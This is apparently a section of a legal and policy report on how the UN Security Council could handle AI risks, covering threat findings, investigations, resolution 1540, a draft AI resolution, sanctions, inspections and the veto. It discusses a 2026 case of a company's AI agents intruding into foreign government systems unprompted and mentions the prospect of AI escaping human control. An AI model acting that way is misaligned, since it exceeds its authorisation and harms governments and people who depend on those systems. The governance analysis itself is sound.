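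A finding of a threat would avoid some of this difficulty, because the Council can describe a situation as dangerous without naming who caused it. It could then call for calm and help the victim, but not impose sanctions on the attacker. Such a finding might also reduce the risk of escalation, because a government could feel justified in replying with missiles if the Council had just called the attack aggression.

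The Council's voting rules are a larger obstacle than the law. De Souza Dias notes that the most serious cyber operations up to 2021 had implicated at least one permanent member. One of her examples is NotPetya, malicious software that in 2017 hit Ukraine's main airport and state banks and forced staff at Chernobyl to monitor radiation by hand. Britain and the United States blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. A permanent member blamed for an attack could veto any finding that the attack threatened the peace, even if the legal case were excellent.

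### A company's agents break into government systems

The most novel case is one in which a company's AI agents enter foreign government systems without the company or any state intending it. Article 39 does not require intent. The Council found that the Ebola outbreak threatened the peace, although nobody had caused it deliberately.

*Aware but Unwired* argues that the Council was designed for "identifiable actors" and "attributable conduct". This better explains why sanctions would be awkward here than why a finding of a threat to the peace would be. The Council can recognise a dangerous situation before it knows whom to blame, such as one in which the victim might mistake an accident for an attack.

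The legal difficulty is whether damage to data or software alone can threaten the peace when no material harm is likely to follow. De Souza Dias finds this unclear, but expects that it might change as governments depend more on data. Under present practice, the intrusion into Australia's health data portal would fall well short of a threat to the peace. It was a serious failure, but nobody is reported to have suffered physical harm, and it created no prospect of conflict between Australia and the United States.

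The case for finding a threat to the peace would be much stronger if AI agents disabled hospitals in several countries and the company operating the agents could not stop them. How the company's home government responded could also matter. In the Libyan case, the Council based its finding partly on Libya's failure to cooperate after an attack. If that government refused to let foreign investigators see the records they needed to stop an attack still under way, the Council could treat the refusal as part of the threat.

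The comparison with Libya is limited because the Council was responding to Libya's alleged support for terrorism, whereas a government may not have known what a private company's agents were doing. The company would also probably be based in the United States or China, and either could veto the finding.

### The race to build more capable systems

A finding that the general AI race threatens the peace would be the most ambitious of the four and the hardest to justify. Its supporters could cite the findings on terrorism and proliferation to show that the Council can deal with a worldwide danger. They could also argue that waiting defeats the purpose of prevention. Security Council Report warns that the security risks of new technologies may become clear only after wide deployment, when they are harder to contain.

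Supporters could add that the harm might be enormous. If Yoshua Bengio is right that people could irreversibly lose control of AI, it would make little sense to require a catastrophe before the Council may act. The International Court of Justice or a later tribunal might well accept this reasoning, given how much discretion the Tadić judges allowed the Council.

But de Souza Dias takes the word "threat" to imply imminence, and experts disagree about whether and when AI could escape human control. The race also consists mostly of lawful work. States had already outlawed biological weapons by treaty when the Council adopted resolution 1540, but no general treaty prohibits companies from building more capable AI. A finding against the race would cover systems developed for medicine and science as well as dangerous ones, and it could give the Council a reason to interfere in almost any country's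 technology policy.

The Council has repeatedly called the spread of nuclear weapons a threat to the peace, but it has not made the same finding about its permanent members' arsenals. It would probably treat AI similarly, describing the danger as terrorists or new competitors obtaining powerful systems, not as the leading countries building them.

A finding would be easier to defend if it named only systems that have already caused serious harm across borders and that their developers know they cannot reliably stop. The Council would then be responding to evidence about particular systems instead of a forecast about the whole industry. Members would still have to agree on who tests for those properties.

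### What can the Council do without a finding?

The Council can do quite a lot about AI without Article 39. It can hold debates, and on 2 September 2026 it held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. The centre thinks that governments that keep endorsing ideas such as "meaningful human control" help to form customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. This will probably take a long time, because governments use that phrase so differently.

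Article 34 lets the Council investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to international friction, to decide whether it is likely to endanger peace. This requirement is much easier to meet than Article 39's. De Souza Dias thinks a general problem such as ransomware is too vague to investigate, but that one incident or a series of them would be specific enough. By the same reasoning, the Council could investigate the agents' break-ins of 2026 but probably not the AI race.

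An investigation would be especially useful for AI because early accounts of an incident can be wrong. One of de Souza Dias's examples is an attempt by cyber criminals to poison a Florida city's water supply in 2021. Two years later, the city's former manager said an employee had probably caused the incident by mistake. If the Council had already found a threat to the peace in a similar case, it would have trouble withdrawing that finding.

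However, a permanent member can veto an investigation or end one it dislikes. In 2015 the Council unanimously set up a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The team blamed both the Syrian government and ISIL, and in 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

The Council can also recommend how states should settle a dispute under Chapter VI of the Charter. A state that is a party to the dispute must abstain from voting, even if it is a permanent member. This abstention rule does not apply to Chapter VII, and members have often ignored it or disputed whether it applied. It also requires a dispute, meaning that one side makes a claim and the other rejects it. Australia's complaint to OpenAI about the intrusion into its portal does not establish a dispute with the United States, because it was addressed to a company.

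The Council can still make a recommendation after a veto blocks a finding, as it did in the Corfu Channel case. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution that would have held Albania responsible. The Council then recommended that both countries take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, and Britain did not vote. The Court ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

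The Court held that a state may not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate the rights of other states. By the same reasoning, a government that knew a company's AI agents were attacking foreign systems and did nothing could be responsible, even though it had not sent them. It would be harder to hold a government responsible if it learned of the attack only afterwards.

For military AI, the Council could also use Article 26, which makes it responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments and submitting them to the UN's members. It would not need to find a threat to the peace first, and the plans would not bind anyone by themselves. But the Council has hardly used this article since the early years of the Cold War, and the permanent members are unlikely to revive it for weapons they are developing.

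Someone also has to bring an incident to the Council. Any UN member may do this under Article 35, so Australia could have raised the intrusion itself. According to the United Nations record of Council practice, the General Assembly can also draw the Council's attention to a dangerous situation. Under Article 99, the Secretary-General may raise any matter that he or she thinks may threaten international peace and security. The Council's rules then require its president to call a meeting, though members have to adopt the agenda.

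António Guterres does not appear to have invoked Article 99 over AI, despite his many warnings. Secretaries-general have reserved the article for grave crises, so it would suit a sudden emergency, such as AI agents spreading through hospital networks, better than a general appeal for regulation. Invoking it brings a matter to the Council's attention but does not oblige the Council to act. Guterres invoked it over the war in Gaza on 6 December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire.

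## What could a binding resolution on AI require, and would it work?

If the Council found that some use of AI threatened the peace, it could order every state to act. Most of its binding resolutions deal with one country or one war. A legislative resolution instead places general, lasting duties on all states. The two main models are resolution 1373 of 2001, on terrorism, and resolution 1540 of 2004, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups.

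A similar resolution against terrorists' misuse of AI could probably pass, but it would add little to existing law. A resolution that required the United States and China to control their own leading developers would do much more for safety, but either country could veto it.

### The terrorism model

The Council adopted resolution 1373 unanimously on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, deny terrorists safe haven, freeze their assets without delay and control its borders. Many of the financial duties came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified by then, and the resolution made those duties binding on every state.

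Marschik (2005) writes in *The Security Council as World Legislator* that before 2001 the Council had set up courts, run territories and drawn borders, but always in response to a particular conflict. In his view, it began to create general and abstract duties with resolution 1373.

A committee of all fifteen Council members monitors compliance. Every UN member sent it a first report within about two years, and the committee later gained a permanent staff of experts, who visit countries that agree to receive them. Many governments changed their laws, but it is much harder to say how much terrorism this prevented.

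The Council did not define terrorism in the resolution, and some governments wrote definitions broad enough to cover protesters and journalists. A duty to punish "misuse of AI" would carry the same risk. A government could jail someone for writing satire with a chatbot and claim that the Council required it.

### The model for weapons of mass destruction

Resolution 1540 is the closer model for AI because it deals with technology as well as people. George W. Bush asked the Council for such a resolution in September 2003. The obvious alternative was to amend the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, but SIPRI's *Appendix 11A* points out that this risked long and politically complicated negotiations. In February 2004 the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a network that had supplied other countries' nuclear programmes. The Council adopted the resolution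 unanimously that April.

The text of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* lays three main duties on every state:

- to give no support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- to pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do any of this, or to assist or finance it
- to control the weapons and "related materials" through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export rules

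Governments have a lot of freedom in how they do this. The laws must be "appropriate" and "effective", but the resolution defines neither word. It also doesn't prescribe a list of goods to control, so each state chooses its own, as the WTO's *United Nations Security Council resolutions and export controls* explains.

Resolution 1540 sets no penalty for a state that fails to comply. According to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the committee's experts have no agreed mandate to approach a government that has not asked for help. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) predicted that the resolution's effect would depend largely on the committee and on the states that supported it.

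### How well have states complied?

Formal compliance with resolution 1540 is high. By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted a first report and 157 had named an official contact, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The committee wrote to the eight states that had not reported in June 2024, according to UN records, but the number of states that have reported has not changed since.

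A first report can also be years old. Liberia, now a Council member, last submitted one in 2013, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. According to the same newsletter, six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, have export control laws, although the Council made such controls compulsory 22 years ago. The Stimson Center reports that when researchers surveyed the official contacts of 105 states, only 34 replied, and many of those had difficulty with reporting or were unsure of their role.

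The committee has been slow. In 2011 the Council asked it to consider preparing a technical guide for states, and it finished its first one, on export controls, in late 2025. Its members also rejected six versions of a yearly work programme in 2025. Laura Navalta, the British diplomat who coordinated the 2026 programme, told UNODA that her team needed only one draft, partly because it avoided subjects likely to cause disagreement. The UAE Mission to the UN said an earlier programme had followed two years of stalemate.

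Members also disagree about how closely the committee should supervise the experts. The United States wants less supervision, while Russia wants strict direction. Security Council Report says that only six of the nine expert posts were filled in March 2026, and that the United States blamed one member's opposition for keeping the experts away from regional meetings.

None of these figures measures whether the resolution has kept weapons from terrorists. It has not stopped every group, since ISIL used mustard gas in Syria in 2015. But if a customs officer delays a suspicious shipment and a plot fails, nobody may ever know. An AI resolution would probably have a similar record, with reports from nearly every state, good laws in some, and little proof that it worked.

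### Could resolution 1540 already cover AI models?

If a company released a model that could guide a user through making a dangerous virus, a footnote defining "related materials" would largely determine whether the resolution required states to control it. The footnote covers materials, equipment and technology that "could be used" to design, develop, produce or use the weapons, and that appear either in relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements or on national control lists.

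The model meets the condition about use. Punzi (2024) argues in *New technologies and AI* that dual-use technology seems to fall outside the resolution because its provisions concern things whose specific purpose is to spread such weapons. This is right for "means of delivery", which must be "specially designed" to carry a weapon, so the term would cover a self-flying drone built to spray anthrax but not an ordinary delivery drone. The condition for related materials, "could be used", is much easier to meet. Control lists already include fermenters, which can grow either vaccines or anthrax.

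The condition about lists is the main obstacle. The best-known list of biological goods comes from the Australia Group, an informal arrangement of just over 40 participants. Its controls cover some technology for making the listed agents, but its members did not write them with general-purpose AI in mind. The controls also exempt information in the public domain, so a model that anyone can download would probably not be covered.

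A national list could fill the gap. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, and someone who steals them can run the model. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. If the rule had survived, one could fairly have argued that resolution 1540 obliged the United States to secure any listed model that could help make a biological weapon. One country's list probably would not create duties for another, however.

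The resolution already requires states to outlaw assistance to non-state groups that try to make biological weapons, which covers a developer who knowingly coaches such a group. It probably does not cover a developer who releases a model without checking what it can do, although such carelessness is the more likely danger.

The Council could close the gap by adding one sentence saying that "technology" includes AI models that give substantial help in making these weapons. The committee could also recommend this interpretation in a voluntary guide. The committee's next full review of the resolution is due by December 2027. UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched* (2025) describes a project in which UN officials and British universities are already studying the subject.

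### A draft for AI, clause by clause

An AI resolution modelled on 1540 might contain these six clauses, whose wording is invented:

1. All states shall refrain from helping any non-state actor to use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction or to attack critical infrastructure.
2. All states shall make such use a crime, along with knowingly assisting or financing it.
3. Every state where a company develops frontier AI shall require that company to test its models for listed dangers before release, protect them from theft and keep the ability to shut them down.
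4. Every state shall notify any affected government within three days of learning that an AI system operated from its territory has entered that government's systems or caused serious harm in its country.
5. A committee of all Council members, with a group of experts, shall collect reports and help states that lack the means to comply.
6. Nothing in this resolution shall hinder peaceful uses of AI or alter existing treaties and the work of the General Assembly.

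The first two clauses would be the easiest to adopt. On biological weapons, they would mostly repeat resolution 1540 and resemble the ban Amodei proposed in September 2026. Their main addition would be to cover attacks on infrastructure, such as a gang using AI agents to shut down a hospital. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as anyone not acting under a state's lawful authority. If the new text copied that definition, the clauses would probably not cover hackers working for an intelligence service.

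Clause 3 would do the most for safety, but "frontier AI" is hard to define. The sponsors could define it by the amount of computing used to train a model, which is easy to measure. But developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold would soon miss dangerous models. The sponsors could instead define it by dangerous abilities, but nobody knows whether a model has them until someone tests it.

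Combining a size limit with ability tests would work better. Any model above the limit would have to take the tests, and only a model that showed a listed ability would face strict controls. The size limit would still need to fall over time. If the new committee copied the 1540 committee's no-objection procedure, a single member could block a reduction. A safer resolution would set a yearly reduction and let the committee change it only by agreement.

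The deadline in clause 4 starts when a government learns of an incident, but a company may know weeks earlier. The clause needs a second deadline, perhaps one day, for companies to tell their own government, to prevent a delay like the one Australia complained about. Even this second deadline would not have warned Hugging Face, because it knew of the attack before OpenAI did.

Clause 5 could avoid some of the 1540 committee's problems if it let the experts contact governments and accept invitations without asking the committee each time. Russia would probably resist this, given its position on the existing experts.

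The draft does not regulate armed forces. Permanent members would almost certainly demand an exemption for military systems before they voted for clause 3 or 4. Resolution 1540 likewise places no limits on their nuclear arsenals.

### Sanctions or inspectors?

If a state ignored its duties, the Council could adopt another resolution to impose sanctions, send inspectors or both. Sanctions work best against a target that needs something from abroad. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, so an embargo could seriously hurt a small country that sheltered a reckless developer. But it would do nothing about a model that people had already copied.

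The Council can also freeze the assets of named people and companies, but it needs evidence it can disclose to them. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a Council sanctions list, because he had no proper chance to defend himself. The Council created an ombudsperson for such cases the following year. Evidence about who directed an AI agent may come from intelligence agencies or confidential company records, so similar complaints are likely.

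Iraq is the main precedent for inspections. After the Gulf War, the Council's resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to accept inspections. Inspectors destroyed tens of thousands of chemical munitions. Iraq hid its biological programme for four years and claimed that the programme's main plant, Al Hakam, made animal feed.

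Inspectors learned that Iraq had imported tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological agents, and the inspectors had the production plant demolished the next year. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

Inspectors can therefore succeed even with equipment that has innocent uses, if they have enough time and access. AI inspectors could trace purchases of chips and electricity, much as the inspectors in Iraq traced the nutrients. But these records show only that someone is doing a lot of computing. To find out whether a company is training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather, inspectors would need access to its machines or to records of what the machines ran.

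*Governing dual-use technologies* suggests that AI agreements may need on-site inspections and access to code and data centres. It contrasts agreements with verification with the Biological Weapons Convention, which states were able to cheat on because it had no formal verification system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), based on published research and 18 expert interviews, finds that researchers have proposed many verification methods but have hardly examined how to put them into practice. It also warns that a badly chosen combination of methods could create new weaknesses.

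Iraq's situation was also unusual. It had lost a war and was under a near-total trade embargo, which the Council had tied to disarmament. The embargo contributed to severe hardship among ordinary Iraqis. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. A government that hosts a leading AI company would fear similar spying, and no such government is as weak as Iraq was in 1991.

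Inspections are better for finding out what a developer is doing, while sanctions give a government a reason to let inspectors in, and the Council needed both in Iraq. For AI, visits by invitation, like those of the Council's counter-terrorism experts, are a more realistic start.

### May the Council legislate at all?

The Charter does not expressly allow the Council to make general laws. In *The Security Council as World Legislature*, Talmon (2005) described the claim that the Council had become a world legislator as revolutionary, because lawyers had long accepted that no such legislature existed. He still thought the Council could legislate within limits, including that its measures be proportionate and linked to international peace and security.

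Several governments were less willing to accept this. India complained in 2004 that the Council was assuming "new and wider powers of legislation" and asked who would "monitor the monitors". Indonesia was also uneasy about the Council's legislative role, and Cuba was uneasy about the resolution's "deliberately ambiguous provisions", according to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a page by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

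The best legal reply is in Article 41 of the Charter, which lets the Council decide on measures short of force. These "may include" trade embargoes and the like, so the list is open-ended. The ICTY judges in the Tadić case relied on this wording when they upheld the Council's power to create a court, which is not on the list either.

Practice also supports the Council. The Council set up the 1540 committee in 2004 for no more than two years, and has since extended the committee's mandate to 2032. India now helps other countries apply the resolution, and in February 2026 it partnered with UNODA to train more than 20 officials from nine countries. This does not prove that the Council had the power, since a state can comply with a rule it thinks unlawful, but it suggests that the objection has lost much of its practical force for weapons of mass destruction.

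The objection is stronger for AI in general. Hou (2023) groups the Council's legislative resolutions into three categories: terrorism, non-proliferation and the smuggling of migrants. The first two clauses of the draft would fit under terrorism and non-proliferation. Requiring safety tests from companies with no link to terrorists would go well beyond these categories and need a much more convincing finding that untested models threaten the peace.

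### Can fifteen states speak for everyone?

Nine Security Council votes can bind all 193 UN members, including states that would have refused to join a treaty on the same subject. The permanent members debated the draft of resolution 1540 among themselves for months before the elected members saw it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*. Inter Press Service's *Gaps Remain in U.N. WMD Resolution* (2014) quotes a critic who called the resolution useful but said it lacked the legitimacy of openly negotiated treaties.

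Developing countries already complain that others write the rules for AI, so a text drafted by five governments would confirm their suspicions. Better procedure could address part of this complaint. Before the vote in 2004, the Council held an open debate with dozens of states that had no seat. During the negotiations, the drafters also added references to cooperation through regional and international organisations, according to the Stimson Center.

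Sponsors of an AI resolution could publish their draft months ahead and ask the General Assembly for comments. They could also let the duties expire after five years, or as soon as a treaty on the same subject took effect. An expiry date would reassure states outside the Council, but it would let any permanent member end the duties by vetoing their renewal.

The Council would still be unrepresentative with better procedure, which is a good reason to keep binding duties narrow, especially those that could restrict poorer countries' access to AI. But this is a weak objection to a ban on helping bioterrorists, because most states have already accepted similar duties by treaty.

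### Can the Council reach the companies?

A resolution places duties on governments, but the Council can also address companies such as OpenAI directly. The International Court of Justice observed in 2010 that the Council had often made demands on actors other than states, and the Council has put North Korean trading companies on its sanctions lists. But it has no police or regulators of its own, so it relies on governments to enforce its decisions. For example, a bank freezes a listed company's account because national law requires it to.

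Clause 3 would therefore depend on national legislation. This is a serious weakness for resolution 1540, because smugglers can send goods through whichever country has the weakest customs service. It would be less of a problem for AI, because good laws in the United States, China, Britain and a few other countries would cover most frontier development even if 150 states did nothing. Without good laws in the United States, however, many of the leading developers would not be covered.

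A duty on all states would still be useful, because it would stop a developer from escaping regulation by moving abroad. Companies can also help by screening the parties they deal with. According to UNODA, the delivery group DHL told UN officials in March 2026 that it checks shipments, customers and suppliers against sanctions lists. Firms that rent out large amounts of computing could check their customers similarly, although a customer can give a false name more easily than it can hide a physical shipment.

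### Why a party to a dispute can still use its veto

The duty to abstain in Article 27 covers only decisions on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI and Article 52, paragraph 3. It does not apply to votes under Chapter VII, such as those on sanctions or legislative resolutions.

The omission was deliberate. At the Yalta conference in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed that a great power should not be able to veto attempts to settle its own disputes peacefully, but that it could veto enforcement action, including action against itself. None of them wanted an organisation that could order action against their own country, and trying to coerce a great power could have started another world war.

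Suppose Australia asked the Council to make the United States control OpenAI's agents. If the two governments were in a dispute, the United States would have to abstain from a vote under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, but the Council could only recommend a solution. To issue an order, the Council would have to act under Chapter VII, where the United States could veto the resolution. A general law on AI would not arise from a dispute, so no permanent member would have to abstain.

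The veto therefore protects the countries that host the leading developers. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met within ten working days of each veto to debate it, which makes vetoes more embarrassing. The Assembly can also recommend that states act, but it can't impose duties like those in the draft.

More hopefully, a permanent member may want the rules itself, as the United States did when it proposed resolutions 1373 and 1540. However, Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, describes how 1540 changed from an initiative against proliferation into a narrower code of conduct that the five permanent members could accept. An AI resolution would probably be narrowed in the same way, with firm duties against terrorists and soft ones for developers. Drafting cannot solve this problem, so the veto is a more serious objection than doubts about the Council's mandate or membership.

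### What have others proposed?

Few published plans for governing AI give the Council a detailed role. Punzi wants it to widen resolution 1540 to cover AI's effect on weapons of mass destruction, with guidelines for states. An advantage is that the resolution's committee and reporting system already exist. But Punzi also discusses generative AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction itself, partly because it can spread propaganda and deepfakes. Including propaganda and deepfakes would be a mistake, because they do harm in a very different way from anthrax and governments could use the resolution to censor critics. An amendment limited to AI's help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would be safer and easier to pass.

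*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, proposing that a coalition of states restrict research that contributes to frontier AI and pressure other states, at first through diplomacy and economic sanctions. The process would start with transparency and confidence-building because governments are not ready for the full agreement. The paper acknowledges that secret projects could defeat the plan.

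A coalition can impose its own sanctions without the Council's approval, so a veto could not stop it. But those sanctions would not bind countries outside the coalition, which could go on selling chips to the target. The Council could require every state to apply the sanctions, provided no permanent member vetoed the resolution. This would be most useful if the United States and China had already joined the coalition and wanted to stop smaller countries from undercutting it.

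*Governing dual-use technologies* raises the possibility of an AI body with permanent seats or extra voting power for the leading AI nations. The United States and China might insist on this, but it would recreate the inequality that other governments resent in the Council.

The Council could still be the last resort for such a body, as it is for the IAEA. In February 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council over its nuclear programme, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. An AI body could likewise investigate suspected violations and refer serious cases. The Council would then have technical findings, which it lacks now. But the arrangement would work mainly against countries that have neither a veto nor a protector with one.

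### Which measures could escape a veto?

After the first debate in July 2023, Deccan Herald's *UN officials urge regulation of artificial intelligence* called the prospect of a legally binding resolution on AI "distant". That is still true of rules for developers, but less true of rules on terrorists' use of AI. The measures below are ranked from most to least likely to avoid a veto, judging by members' positions in autumn 2026.

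| Measure | Chance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regular briefings on AI and security | Good | They put no duty on any state |
| Sanctions on a terrorist group that misuses AI | Good, if no permanent member protects the group | The Council already has sanctions on ISIL and Al-Qaida |
| A statement that resolution 1540 covers AI-assisted weapons | Fair | All five voted for resolution 1540, but some may dislike widening it |
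| A binding ban on helping non-state groups misuse AI | Fair | All five oppose terrorism, but they may disagree about cyberattacks |
| A duty to notify other states of AI incidents | Low | Governments would have to reveal failures by their own companies |
| National controls on frontier developers | Very low | The United States rejects international rules for its companies |
| International inspection of developers | Close to none | Developers' host governments would have to open their most valuable technology to rivals |

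Briefings come first partly because members can arrange them by a procedural vote, which can't be vetoed. The Stimson Center thought Slovenia's request for them might be a practical way forward. A standing request to the Secretary-General would be more reliable, but Russia could block it.

The Council might not need a new resolution for the sanctions. If the group belonged to ISIL or Al-Qaida, the existing sanctions committee could list it for that link, whatever software it used.

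A draft resolution can fail even if it mostly restates existing law. In April 2024 Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft affirming that states must not place nuclear weapons in orbit, which the Outer Space Treaty has prohibited since 1967. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia called the draft a political ploy and wanted a ban on all weapons in space. It could respond the same way to a modest draft on AI and biological weapons, by demanding a broader one that it knew others would reject.

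A duty to report incidents has slightly better prospects than controls on developers, because the United States and China have a similar agreement with each other. The Center on International Cooperation thinks such narrow deals and the UN's wider talks on AI might eventually converge. If the two countries found their incident channel useful, they could ask the Council to extend part of it to all countries. They would be much less willing to let other governments set the terms.

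A disaster could change the order quickly. All fifteen Council members voted for resolution 1373 less than three weeks after the 11 September attacks, though no government could have pushed it through the day before them. If an American company's AI agents caused many deaths, the United States might propose controls on developers that it rejects today. The Council would then be writing technical rules in a hurry, with little time to argue over definitions. Governments that want a careful text, including those that doubt the Council should legislate, therefore have a reason to work on one beforehand.
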